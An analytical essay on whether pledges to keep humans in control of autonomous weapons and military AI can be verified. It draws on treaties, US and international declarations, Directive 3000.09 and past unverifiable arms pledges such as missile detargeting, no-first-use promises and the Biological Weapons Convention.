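| What breaks the rule | Using, making, stockpiling or transferring anti-personnel mines | The same acts with most cluster munitions | Attacking without a human decision |
| Deadline for destroying stocks | Four years | Eight years | None, because the drones stay legal |
| What states report | Stocks, destruction and mined areas | Stocks, destruction and contaminated areas | Perhaps numbers of drones and control stations |
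| What a researcher can find afterwards | Mines in the ground | Casings and unexploded submunitions | Wreckage that rarely shows who chose the target |

The reports have been useful. Members of the Mine Ban Treaty have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, often with foreign observers present. Members can also vote to send a fact-finding mission to a state they suspect of breaking the treaty, but by 2025 they had never done so.

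Outside researchers have caught violations too. In 2011 Yemeni government forces laid mines near Sanaa, which kept injuring villagers. Journalists and human rights investigators reported the mines, and in November 2013 the government admitted a violation. The investigators did not need to know who had given the order or what anyone intended, because laying the mines was itself a violation.

Villagers who photograph the crater from a drone attack cannot prove whether an operator approved it, because the crater would look the same either way. A civil society monitor could still collect their reports and compare them with any records that states publish.

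The cluster munitions treaty is also easy to check because its definitions are physical. It exempts a munition with fewer than ten submunitions if each weighs more than four kilograms, can detect and engage a single target, and has electronic self-destruct and self-deactivation devices. An inspector can count and weigh submunitions. The drafters allowed these submunitions partly because they find their own targets instead of exploding across a wide area. Humanitarian aims can conflict here, because a human-decision requirement restricts weapons that find targets without a person.

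### Leaving the CCW

States negotiated the treaties banning landmines and cluster munitions outside the CCW after failing to get bans inside it. In 1996 CCW members tightened their rules on landmines but did not ban them. Canada then invited willing governments to write a ban, and 122 states signed the resulting treaty 14 months later. Norway started a similar process for cluster munitions in 2007, and states adopted that treaty the following year.

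The UN General Assembly is another route, since it can adopt a treaty by vote. In 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty at a UN conference. The General Assembly adopted the treaty within a week, by 154 votes to 3.

Løvold concludes from the November conference that states serious about binding rules will have to pursue them outside the CCW. Some of the 163 supporters of the October resolution may not follow, because the resolution called for negotiations within the CCW and some governments care a good deal about the forum. Britain calls the CCW "uniquely suited" to the subject, and Turkey wants to keep working there by consensus. Russia considers discussions anywhere else counterproductive.

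Outside the CCW, a majority could require sealed recorders and create a treaty body without facing a veto. Friendly states could test the equipment on one another, which would at least produce evidence about false alarms, costs and lost recordings. But the United States, Russia and Israel would probably stay out, as they have with the mine and cluster munitions treaties, so the treaty body would have no access to their recordings.

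A treaty on autonomous weapons could also lose members if their rivals stay outside it. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left the Mine Ban Treaty between December 2025 and February 2026. All five border Russia, which never joined and has used mines extensively in Ukraine. They left openly under the treaty's withdrawal clause, and better verification would not have kept them in, because Russia's use of mines was not in doubt. New Zealand could promise human approval for every drone attack at little risk, but Ukraine would be making that promise while fighting an army that was not bound by it.

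## Voluntary declarations on military AI

A government that refuses a treaty may still sign a statement about how it will use military AI. These statements are not legally binding and none provides for inspections, but they could still influence a rival.

A public promise gives a state's officers a standard to follow, and a defence ministry lawyer can quote it to a contractor who wants to leave out the human approval step. Other governments can see that a state has changed its mind when it stops repeating the promise. Diplomats can ask how a state is carrying out its declaration without accusing it of anything. Signatories can compare training manuals and test methods, which may show what precautions an army takes without revealing how its weapons work.

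### Cheap promises and costly ones

A state that plans to cheat can sign a statement as easily as an honest state can. Suppose a government thinks there is a 70% chance that its rival sincerely intends to keep a human in the loop. If 95% of sincere governments and 90% of insincere ones would sign such a statement, the rival's signature raises that estimate only to 71%.

Suppose the rival also invites foreign observers to an exercise in which its drones lose their radio link and have to break off their attacks. The exercise would reveal some of the army's methods, and a state that relies on autonomous attacks would have to fake it. If 60% of sincere governments would send such an invitation but only 10% of insincere ones, the invitation by itself raises the estimated chance that the rival is sincere from 70% to 93%. In the earlier stag hunt, where being cheated meant losing the fleet, a state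 had to be about 85% sure of its rival before it would comply. The invitation raises the estimate above that threshold, while the signature leaves it below.

Other burdensome steps include publishing rules that bind a state's own officers and buying drones with a separate approval unit that observers can see. None of these steps proves compliance, since an army could show visitors its compliant drones and keep others elsewhere.

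The main statements so far are mostly cheap.

| Statement | The human's role | Who supported it | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, Britain and France, 2022 | Human control of all actions critical to "informing and executing" nuclear decisions | Three nuclear powers | None |
| Summit in The Hague, February 2023 | Appropriate human oversight | About 60 states, including the US and China | Another summit |
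| US-led Political Declaration, November 2023 | A "responsible human chain of command and control" | Nearly 60 states by late 2024, without China or Russia | Publish "appropriate" information and hold meetings |
| Summit in Seoul, September 2024 | Human involvement in the use of force, and human control of nuclear use | More than 60 states, including the US but not China | Another summit |
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | US and China | None |
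| Summit in A Coruña, February 2026 | Builds on the two earlier summits | 35 of 85 states, without the US or China | Further work among the willing |

### The Political Declaration of 2023

The United States presented its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023 and a revised version that November. Under the declaration, states should review the legality of their systems, test them, have senior officials oversee the most consequential ones, train users to resist automation bias, and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

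The declaration does not call for a human decision on each attack. An officer orders the launch and answers for it, so all three versions of the small armed drone could operate within a "responsible human chain of command and control", even the one with no human in or on the loop. The February version of the declaration included a commitment to human control over the use of nuclear weapons, but the November version left that out.

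Endorsing states agree to release appropriate information about how they carry out the measures, but each state decides what is appropriate. Their representatives met in Maryland in March 2024 to discuss putting the measures into practice. Such meetings are probably the most useful part of the arrangement, but they mainly bring together American allies and partners, who have less reason than rivals to fear one another's drones.

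The declaration required little change from the United States, its main sponsor. Its provisions on "explicit, well-defined uses" and on the ability to disengage or deactivate a system repeat principles that the Pentagon adopted in 2020. Any change in practice would therefore have to come mainly from other militaries, some of which had no such principles.

### From sixty signatures to thirty-five

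The Netherlands and South Korea started a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). China endorsed the text from the first summit, in The Hague, but not the one from the second, in Seoul. Hiebert reports in *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* that China, Israel, Russia and the United States all declined to sign the third text, *Pathways to Action*, in Spain. That text tried to turn the ideas of the first two summits into practical steps. It drew on a report by an expert commission that called for human responsibility at every stage from design to use, and for a permanent international dialogue on military AI.

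A rival can learn more from a refusal to sign than from a signature. In the example above, a signature raised the estimate of sincerity by one percentage point, but a refusal would lower it from 70% to 54%, because signing is easy and few sincere governments would decline. Real refusals are harder to interpret because a government may object to the hosts, the forum or an unrelated paragraph. If 40% of sincere governments and 50% of insincere ones would refuse, a refusal lowers the estimate only to 65%.

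The American refusal fits a wider change. The United States voted for the UN General Assembly's resolution on autonomous weapons in 2024 and against its successor in December 2025, which passed by 164 votes to 6. Bruun and colleagues suggest that the change of administration, international tensions and the resolution's wording all contributed. On the day of the 2025 vote, the United States also opposed a more general resolution on military AI, which 167 states supported. These votes made the reversal easy to see, but Washington appears to have faced few consequences for it.

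Hiebert wants middle powers to carry on and preserve a code of conduct until the military powers see its value. The article also quotes Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office responsible for autonomy policy, warning that such negotiations may become disconnected from what armies are doing. Both could be right, because thirty-five states can agree on useful test methods but cannot reassure anyone about the American or Chinese fleets.

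### Human control of nuclear weapons

The nuclear statements are shorter and concern a decision that leaders have strong reasons to keep for themselves. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France told a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty that they would maintain human control and involvement in all actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use. They described this as long-standing policy, so they were not promising to change anything.

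In Lima in November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on a narrower formula than the 2022 statement, covering only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Suppose software examines radar data, reports five incoming missiles and recommends a response, and a president with ten minutes to decide accepts the recommendation. This satisfies the Lima formula because a human made the decision. The 2022 statement also covers "informing" the decision, so a person should be involved in judging whether the missiles are real. Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, made that kind of judgment in September 1983, when he decided that a satellite warning of American missiles was false.

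Neither statement gives a rival any evidence. Both may still be believable, because a leader who hands the decision to a machine loses control of the country's most dangerous weapons. The main reason a leader might do so is fear that an enemy will kill the leadership first. That fear led the Soviet Union to build Perimeter, a system for passing on launch orders after such an attack, though it reportedly still relied on officers in a bunker.

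In June 2025, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged all nuclear-armed states to agree that humans, not machines, would make any decision to use nuclear weapons. Later that year the General Assembly passed a resolution calling for human control of nuclear command systems that use AI. More than 100 states supported it, but the United States and Russia voted against it. The American vote does not show that Washington has abandoned its 2022 pledge, since a state may accept a principle in its own words and still oppose a UN text on the same subject.

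### The Manchester Compact

Britain's latest proposal covers AI in general. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always retain control over AI systems. Britain will seek this agreement, which it calls the "Manchester Compact", when it chairs the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four aims for the proposed compact: people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers disclose risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts can check how developers manage those risks, and AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

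The announcement mainly addresses the risk of AI that improves itself without human direction, and does not mention weapons or armed forces. But its third aim is a form of outside checking, which the declarations on military AI lack. Extending these checks from developers to armies would be very difficult, because it is harder for an army to show a drone to its enemy than for a company to show a model to government experts.

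The G20 includes the United States, China and Russia, and Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain needs American and Chinese support. Britain has not yet backed the proposal with a law of its own. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government wants international agreement before it introduces dedicated legislation. Waiting may be sensible for British companies, but other states would learn more about Britain's intentions from a law that required some sacrifice from Britain.

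### Directive 3000.09 as a message to rivals

The Pentagon wrote Directive 3000.09 for its own staff but published the text, so Russian and Chinese officers can read what American officers are supposed to do. In that respect it works like a declaration, and a fairly burdensome one, because it obliges American officials to follow a procedure.

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the latest public edition, requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" about using force. The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that this does not require manual control of the weapon. A person must assess the surroundings and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate autonomously. A commander who checks that a road is free of civilians, then sends drones to attack any armoured vehicle there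 for the next 30 minutes, could therefore comply without seeing the targets.

The review procedure is stricter. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before the armed forces receive them. The rule covers weapons with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes, as well as existing weapons modified to become autonomous. If an American programmer deleted the line of code that makes the small drone wait for approval, the new version would normally need this review.

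Systems can escape the review in several ways. A semi-autonomous weapon is exempt if the army does not *intend* it to apply force autonomously in any mode, so an unused autonomous ability might escape review. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) points out that officials can also waive the review for urgent military need. And the directive does not apply to systems that are not weapons, which may leave out a headquarters program that only recommends targets. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for closing that last gap by treating the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system in its own right.

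A rival can read the Pentagon's procedure for reviewing autonomous weapons but cannot see whether officials follow it. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that the Pentagon would not comment on the review of any particular weapon. The Pentagon could publish the number of reviews, approvals, refusals and waivers each year without naming a weapon. A rival could not verify those numbers, but Congress could, and officials would take a risk by lying to it.

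### The overdue revision

In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September. No revised text appears to have become public by early December. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or kept the new version secret. A secret directive could still restrain American officers, but rivals would not learn what it required.

The order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), gives some idea of the direction. It calls for faster adoption of AI that respects the chain of command, and it requires systems to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. A human on the loop would meet that definition. The memorandum criticises competitors for using AI with little regard for human oversight, but it does not repeat the directive's phrase about human judgement.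 It also requires rigorous testing, which the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* describes as a departure from earlier guidance.

The memorandum also requires a review of the directive every year, whereas the 2012 and 2023 editions could each stay in force for up to ten years. Annual reviews would help the rules keep up with the technology. They would also make the promise less useful to a rival, who could rely on today's wording only until the next review.

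Congress could make the commitment harder to reverse. According to NOTUS, the Senate committee's draft defence bill would require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons and share details of its safety tests. The Arms Control Association reports that a more limited House version mainly directs the Pentagon to update the directive, and that it is uncertain whether the Senate's rules will become law. *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (Vincent, 2026) reports that one senator has asked the Pentagon what protections the new directive will contain.

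### Have the statements changed what armies do?

Good evidence that a declaration had an effect would be a weapon that an army cancelled, delayed or redesigned because of it. Little such evidence is public, and what is public is ambiguous. In 2019, seven years after the first edition of Directive 3000.09, a Pentagon spokesperson reportedly said that no weapon had yet been required to go through the directive's senior review. This does not show whether the rule was effective, because the review may have discouraged officers from proposing autonomous weapons, the technology may not have been ready, or every project may have fitted an exemption.

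More recent evidence shows armies moving towards autonomy regardless of what they have signed. Sputnik (2026), a Russian state news agency, relayed Western reports that the Pentagon had revised its targeting doctrine. Humans initiate action under the current rules, but the new doctrine reportedly describes a possible move to systems in which AI initiates it under human control. Sputnik has an obvious interest in the story, but it also quotes a spokesperson for the US Joint Chiefs of Staff confirming that the doctrine had changed.

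The Pentagon is also setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command and wants it to begin operating by October 2027. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) quotes a mission statement about building cheap uncrewed weapons quickly and in large numbers. A command that runs thousands of drones could still require a person to approve each attack. But a rival will probably give more weight to money, staff and a four-star headquarters than to a phrase about judgement, because they commit real resources.

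China's military procurement raises similar doubts. Hiebert cites Georgetown University researchers who studied thousands of requests issued since 2022 and found prototypes of AI that can identify and strike targets. China endorsed the text in The Hague during that period. The requests do not violate the text, which never prohibited such weapons, but they show that outsiders can learn something about an army's intentions from what it tries to buy, even when its declarations are vague.

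### Confidence-building measures

Supporters see declarations as first steps that give officials shared terms and a reason to meet, and rarely claim that they prove anything. The history of nuclear inspections offers some support for this view, since the strongest systems grew out of weaker ones. Critics reply that declarations set no test that a state could fail, and that a state can point to its declaration whenever others ask for a treaty. According to Bruun and colleagues, some states also told Guterres that initiatives outside the UN could fragment the effort and undermine more inclusive talks.

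What follows a declaration largely determines whether it achieves more than delay. The usual proposals for follow-up are confidence-building measures, voluntary steps meant to reduce suspicion without proving compliance. Ioana Puscas of UNIDIR begins *AI and International Security* (2023) by mapping the risks, from technical failures to accidental escalation, so that states can look for measures to address them. Horowitz and Paul Scharre list specific measures in *AI and International Stability* (2021).

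| Measure | What a rival could learn | What would remain hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange test methods | Whether an army tests what its drones do when they lose contact | The results, and the software in use now |
| Mark autonomous vehicles | Which ones may act without an operator | Unmarked vehicles with the same ability |
| Keep autonomous weapons out of agreed areas | Whether any uncrewed vehicles enter | Whether a vehicle outside the area has an operator |
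| Agree on how to handle incidents | How the owner explains a collision or shot | Whether the explanation is true |

Keeping weapons out of an area is the easiest of these to check if the states exclude all armed uncrewed vehicles, including those under human control. A patrol could then report any armed drone boat in a disputed strait without working out what software it was running. Both navies would also have to give up using armed drone boats with a human in the loop in the strait.

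The model for an incidents agreement is the one the American and Soviet navies made in 1972, after years of collisions and dangerous manoeuvres. It set rules for ships and aircraft operating close together, and officers from the two navies met every year to review complaints. Sean Lynn-Jones, in *A Quiet Success for Arms Control* (1985), credits it with reducing dangerous encounters. Captains could see the other ship's manoeuvres, but a navy watching a drone boat cannot tell whether anyone is steering it.

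An agreement of this kind could still prevent a malfunction from starting a fight. Suppose one side's drone boat fires on a patrol vessel at night. If the boat's owner calls within minutes, says it did not order the shot, and withdraws every boat of that type, the other side can watch the boats leave and see that the immediate danger has passed, even if it does not believe the explanation.

A crisis call can help only if the other government accepts it. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina, the US defence secretary asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, and China declined.

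## Military pledges that could not be verified

Long before the debate over drones, governments made military promises that their rivals could not check. Archives, defectors and satellite images have since shown whether several of those promises were kept.

### The promise to stop aiming missiles

The military pledge most similar to a promise about a drone's approval setting was about the target settings of nuclear missiles. In Moscow in January 1994, Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin announced that their strategic missiles would have no targets from 30 May. They also declared that the two countries would no longer run their nuclear forces day to day "in a manner that presumes they are adversaries" (GovInfo, *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*, 1994).

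A ballistic missile steers towards coordinates in its guidance computer, which can hold several sets. To detarget the missile, a crew selects a harmless set or removes the coordinates. After detargeting, the computers on three of the four American missile types held no targets, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The older Minuteman III always needed a reference point to keep its guidance aligned, so the Americans aimed it at open ocean.

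The Russian method was easier to undo. Bruce Blair, the former launch officer who described the unlock codes of eight zeros, told Congress in *Russian Nuclear Policy and the Status of Detargeting* (Blair, 1997) that the missiles switched to a "zero flight plan" but kept their wartime targets in memory. He said a single order from Moscow over a computer network could re-aim every silo-based missile at the United States in ten seconds, and that American crews could re-aim theirs just as fast. Russian commanders gave longer times. *Russian nuclear missile de-targeting and the presidential narrative* (Waller, 1997) quotes one who needed "a matter of minutes" to retarget and launch most of his missiles, and an admiral who needed an hour for those on submarines.

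Neither country could check where the other's missiles were aimed. Weldon (1997), in *Opening Statement of the Honorable Curt Weldon*, told the same hearing that the US defence secretary, William Perry, had conceded in a 1996 letter that "there are no procedures to verify detargeting". Inspectors would have had to look inside guidance computers, where they might have seen the target list, the most secret list in the arsenal. They would also have learned the setting only at the moment of inspection. Altmann makes the same two objections to inspecting a drone's software. Waller nonetheless counted 147 occasions by the end of 1996 on which senior American officials said that no Russian missiles were aimed at the United States, which none of them could have known.

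Supporters valued the detargeting agreement as a sign of better relations and as protection against accidents, according to the Arms Control Association's *Yeltsin Offers (Confusing) 'Detargeting' Pledge*. By Blair's account, an American missile launched by mistake would fall in the ocean, but a Russian one would switch back at launch to its main wartime target, which might be Chicago. If so, the agreement protected Russians from American accidents but not Americans from Russian ones. A promise to require human approval for drone attacks could be similarly one-sided if one army programs its drones to fly home after a fault and the other programs them to attack.

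No evidence has emerged that either country broke the agreement. But breaking it would have gained a country perhaps ten seconds, which is also all the protection the agreement gave its rival. In January 2022 the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France declared that they were not targeting one another, or anyone else, with nuclear weapons. Seven weeks later Russia invaded Ukraine and raised the alert level of its nuclear forces, and the other four could not tell whether its missiles still had the harmless setting.

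In Paris in May 1997, Yeltsin announced, apparently by accident, that Russia would remove the warheads from missiles aimed at NATO countries. His aides quickly explained that he only meant Russia would stop aiming them. Removing the warheads would have been a much stronger pledge, because inspectors can see whether a missile has a warhead and technicians need far longer than ten seconds to put one back.

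An army could reverse a drone's approval setting about as quickly as a missile's target setting, but it would gain much more by doing so. Retargeting happens once, just before a launch, while an army that switched off human approval could benefit for the rest of the war, in every attack where jamming cut the link between its drones and their operators.

### Promises not to use nuclear weapons first

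On the day of its first nuclear test, in October 1964, China promised never to be the first to use nuclear weapons. It has kept that promise for 62 years, but the United States, Britain and France have not used nuclear weapons in that time either, and none of them made the same promise. China's record is therefore weak evidence that the promise restrained it.

Rivals have had to judge China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first by the forces it built. For decades those forces fit the promise well. China had a few hundred warheads at most, usually stored apart from the missiles, and many of the missiles took hours to fuel. A government that planned to strike first would probably have built a larger, faster force, since an attack with this one would have left the United States or the Soviet Union with plenty of weapons to retaliate.

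China's nuclear forces have changed since about 2020. The Pentagon now estimates that China has more than 600 warheads. In 2021, researchers using commercial satellite images found three fields with roughly 300 new missile silos. China is also building an early-warning system that would let it launch before incoming missiles land, and it may keep some warheads on missiles in peacetime.

Those who still believe China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first argue that its small force had become vulnerable to accurate American missiles, and that firing after an enemy has fired would not break the promise. Sceptics reply that China has accurate regional missiles that can carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead, which would suit a limited first strike on a military base. Chinese strategists have also debated whether the promise would still hold if an enemy attacked their nuclear forces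 with conventional weapons. The new silos do not settle the argument, because a country would want them whether it feared an attack or planned one. China's earlier forces were badly suited to striking first, which reassured its rivals more than the promise did, but much of that reassurance is now gone.

The Soviet Union made the same promise in June 1982. The Warsaw Pact, its alliance with Eastern European states, had the larger conventional army in Europe and expected to need nuclear weapons less than NATO did. Western governments mostly dismissed the promise as propaganda.

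Historians can now compare Moscow's 1982 pledge with the Warsaw Pact's war plans, but the best-known plans predate the pledge and so cannot show that Moscow broke it. The one in the Wilson Center's *Secret Plan for Nuclear War in Europe* dates from 1964. It assumed that NATO would strike first and that Soviet-led troops would then reach the area around Lyon within nine days. The latest plan that The Washington Times (2006) described when Poland opened its files that year was apparently from 1979.

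More damaging evidence comes from East German military papers, which the defence ministry in Bonn studied after reunification. The Wilson Center published the ministry's report in English. Analysts who have used these archives describe plans for nuclear strikes early in a war, even if NATO used only conventional weapons. The Washington Examiner's *Combing the Cold War Archives*, a commentary on Warsaw Pact documents, dates the end of pre-emptive nuclear planning to 1986, four years after the promise.

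Soviet leaders might have refused to carry out their military's plans, since general staffs prepare for things their governments may forbid. In a declassified assessment published by the National Security Archive, American intelligence analysts judged that Soviet leaders would approve first use of nuclear weapons only to pre-empt a large nuclear attack by NATO or to avoid general defeat. Soviet-bloc theorists gave serious attention only to pre-emption. A pre-emptive strike would have broken the promise not to use nuclear weapons first, although the leaders who ordered it might have believed that NATO was about to attack. Similarly, an army could intend to keep a human in its drone attacks and still write a manual for removing the human as soon as the enemy seemed ready to remove its own.

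Russia formally dropped the promise in November 1993. Blair explains that its conventional army had collapsed and that planners meant to compensate with nuclear weapons. Keeping the promise had required little sacrifice from Moscow in 1982, when its army was strong, but required much more by 1993.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

In November 1969, President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, whatever other countries did. American officials thought that a state with nuclear weapons had little need for germs, which act slowly and can drift back over the troops who release them. The United States destroyed its stocks over the next few years.

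The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, bans its members from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. It has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of breaking the ban can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto any action.

Under the convention, the legality of an activity depends on its purpose. *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (CBW Events, 2026) explains that this rule, known as the general purpose criterion, forbids everything relevant to the convention unless a state holds it for a permitted purpose, in types and quantities that fit that purpose. The rule is broad enough to cover diseases nobody has discovered yet, but it makes inspection difficult because a laboratory can use the same equipment to make a vaccine or a weapon. *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech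 Presents a Window of Opportunity* (Fluegel, 2025) reports that some specialists increasingly believe true verification may be impossible for this reason.

#### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention but expanded its weapons programme. From the mid-1970s, much of the work took place at Biopreparat, a network of institutes that officially developed medicines and vaccines. The whole programme employed tens of thousands of people, who prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox for use as weapons.

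In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. The United States voiced its suspicions in 1980, but anthrax does infect livestock, and some respected American scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible. The Biological Weapons Convention gave nobody the right to inspect the site. In 1992 an American-led team was able to interview the victims' families and map where the victims had been, and found that most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the plant.

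Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, exposed the Soviet biological weapons programme after defecting to Britain in October 1989, 14 years after the Biological Weapons Convention took effect. Britain and the United States pressed Mikhail Gorbachev in private, partly because they did not want to weaken him. British and American experts visited four Soviet institutes in January 1991 and were not convinced by what their hosts told them.

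Soviet experts, including Biopreparat's deputy head, Ken Alibek, visited American sites that December. By his own account, Alibek had believed for years that the Americans had a secret programme too, and the visit persuaded him that they did not. He left for the United States in 1992, the year Yeltsin admitted that the Soviet programme had existed. Russia never opened its main military laboratories to Western inspectors, and in 1997 Waller still listed an active biological weapons programme among the country's military projects.

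If Alibek's account is right, the American promise failed to reassure at least some of the people it was meant for, even though the United States was keeping it. This is the stag hunt problem, in which each side would comply if it trusted the other. But Soviet leaders might also have wanted the weapons regardless of what the Americans had.

#### From the failed protocol to AI

In the 1990s, members of the Biological Weapons Convention negotiated a protocol that would have added compulsory declarations, visits to laboratories and investigations of suspected violations. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that the checks would not catch a determined cheat but would expose secrets from its biodefence programme and its drug companies. Supporters thought that even imperfect visits would make a large secret programme harder to run. Biopreparat would have been a good test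 of that view, since its managers had to disguise whole factories.

Formal work on verification did not resume until 2022, when members set up a working group that decides by consensus. According to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026), members had provisionally agreed on 93.5% of the group's draft report by late August 2026, including almost all the text on verification. But no government has to stand by the parts it accepted if the whole report fails. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who had presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without a deal the process "risks imploding". The group's last session is on 7–11 December 2026.

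If states agreed on the verification text, the Biological Weapons Convention's 2027 review conference would create another group to discuss possible measures, but inspections would not begin. In February the United States wanted that group to consider only the articles on banning and destroying weapons. Many other states wanted a wider scope, and some wanted to include the article on sharing technology for peaceful purposes. Governments have also argued over whether the text should mention "legally-binding" measures. The United States questioned that phrase again in August, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026).

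In 2025, the United States briefly seemed ready to go much further. On 23 September, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that it would lead an effort to enforce the convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Fluegel notes that Russia called the idea "brilliant". The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026) reports that the White House then released no plan and American diplomats submitted no working paper to the December talks. It says four US departments instead held a lunchtime event in Geneva, where a senior State Department official, Thomas DiNanno, listed ways AI might help, such as filling in declarations, flagging worrying research and monitoring supply chains. He mentioned verification in his last paragraph, without connecting it to AI. No detailed American proposal appears to have followed.

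AI could still help find suspicious laboratories. Suppose 10 of 10,000 laboratories secretly work on weapons, and software that scans scientific papers and purchase records flags 90% of those and 1% of the rest. It would flag nine weapons laboratories and about 100 others. Somebody would then have to visit all of them to work out what each was for, but the convention gives nobody the right to do so.

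The convention has done some good. CBW Events points out that biological weapons have spread less in the past half-century than many people feared, and gives the convention much of the credit. How much it deserves is unclear, because most governments may never have wanted such weapons. But one of the three governments that kept the convention's official documents committed the largest known violation.

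### Withdrawn warheads and abandoned lasers

Two other promises without inspections did better. On 27 September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would bring home its ground-launched tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons and remove tactical nuclear weapons from its surface ships and attack submarines. Gorbachev made similar promises eight days later, and Yeltsin added to them in January 1992. Neither side negotiated a treaty, which would have taken years, or inspected the other's depots.

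Both governments had their own reasons to act because the Soviet Union was breaking up, with thousands of warheads scattered across republics that would soon be independent. Washington and Moscow both wanted those warheads back in Russia, and Moscow had moved them there by mid-1992. Foreign governments could see some of the withdrawals, because the warheads' guards and specialist units left with them, but could not see how many warheads Russia kept in storage.

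The cuts were large, but nobody outside Russia knows their exact size. Blair put the Russian stock at 22,000 tactical weapons in 1997, whereas most outside estimates today are below 2,000. The United States has accused Russia of breaking some of its promises, particularly the one about ground-launched weapons. The Russian army still has short-range missiles that can carry nuclear warheads. Blair also warned in 1997 that Russia might again deploy tactical weapons along its borders, including in Belarus, and in 2023 Russia announced that it was sending some there. Checking would have been difficult even with inspectors. armscontrol.ru's *Meeting Summary* notes that the two sides disagreed about which weapons were tactical.

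A 1995 protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons bans lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently. The technology was close to use when states adopted the protocol. The US Army cancelled a laser weapon that year, and a Chinese company had been advertising one for export. Since then, pilots have occasionally reported eye injuries or laser beams pointed at their aircraft, but no army is known to have blinded enemy soldiers with lasers on any significant scale.

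Armies gave up little by accepting the ban on blinding lasers. A soldier who can aim a laser at an enemy's eyes can usually shoot the enemy instead, and the protocol allows lasers that dazzle temporarily or damage sensors. Violations would also leave evidence, since doctors would notice if 50 soldiers came back from one battle with burned retinas. But doctors could not tell from the injuries in a drone attack whether a human had approved it.

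### What counting agreements can show

These cases are a small and uneven sample. Wan and colleagues, at Uppsala University, sorted 128 arms control agreements made between 1817 and 2021 by how much oversight they provided. Under the strictest agreements, an independent body checks compliance. Under others, states report on themselves or can only raise concerns with one another. The largest group, nearly 40% of the agreements (about 50), had no oversight.

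Wan and colleagues treat this as a warning for military AI and compare autonomous weapons with biological ones. Both can use civilian equipment, and major powers have resisted binding checks on both. The figure shows that states often sign agreements without any means of checking compliance, but it is not evidence that they later break those agreements, because the study did not compare compliance with and without oversight.

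Some agreements may lack oversight because they did not need it. The oldest agreement in the set is presumably the one of 1817 in which Britain and the United States limited their warships on the Great Lakes. Anyone on the shore could see a warship, so inspectors would have added little. The interwar treaties on battleships had no inspectors for a similar reason. States may also leave out inspections because no state much wants the weapon. A comparison of how often states break agreements with and without inspections would have to allow for these differences. Otherwise, inspections might appear to cause cheating only because states demand them where cheating is most tempting.

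Counting agreements also gives each one the same weight, whether it covers a few boats or thousands of nuclear warheads. The analysis came out of a two-day research event in April 2026. Its 40% figure is a share of agreements, although one heading calls it a share of regulated weapons.

### Why some promises lasted

| Promise | What rivals could see | Gain from secret cheating | What later evidence showed |
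|---|---|---|---|
| China: no first use, 1964 | Missiles and silos | Possibly large, but only in a nuclear war | No first use; forces now better suited to it |
| Biological weapons ban, 1972 | Buildings, but not their purpose | Large to Moscow, small to Washington | A huge Soviet programme |
| Soviet Union: no first use, 1982 | Missiles and exercises | Possibly large, but only in a nuclear war | Plans for early strikes; Russia dropped the promise in 1993 |
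| Tactical nuclear cuts, 1991 | Some withdrawals, but not stocks | Small at first, larger as Russia's army weakened | Deep cuts, apparently incomplete in Russia |
| Missiles without targets, 1994 | Nothing about the setting | Ten seconds to an hour | No known violation; Russia kept wartime targets in memory |
| Blinding laser ban, 1995 | Eye injuries and weapons for sale | Small | No known large-scale use |

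Low military value explains the laser ban well and helps explain the missile agreement, since neither country gave up anything it would miss. But the value has to be low for every party, and governments can misjudge what a rival wants. American officials thought biological weapons were nearly useless to a nuclear power, while the Soviet Union was spending heavily on them. The value can also change, as it did when Russia's army collapsed. Requiring human approval for drone attacks would likewise become a greater military disadvantage once an enemy started jamming the radio links.

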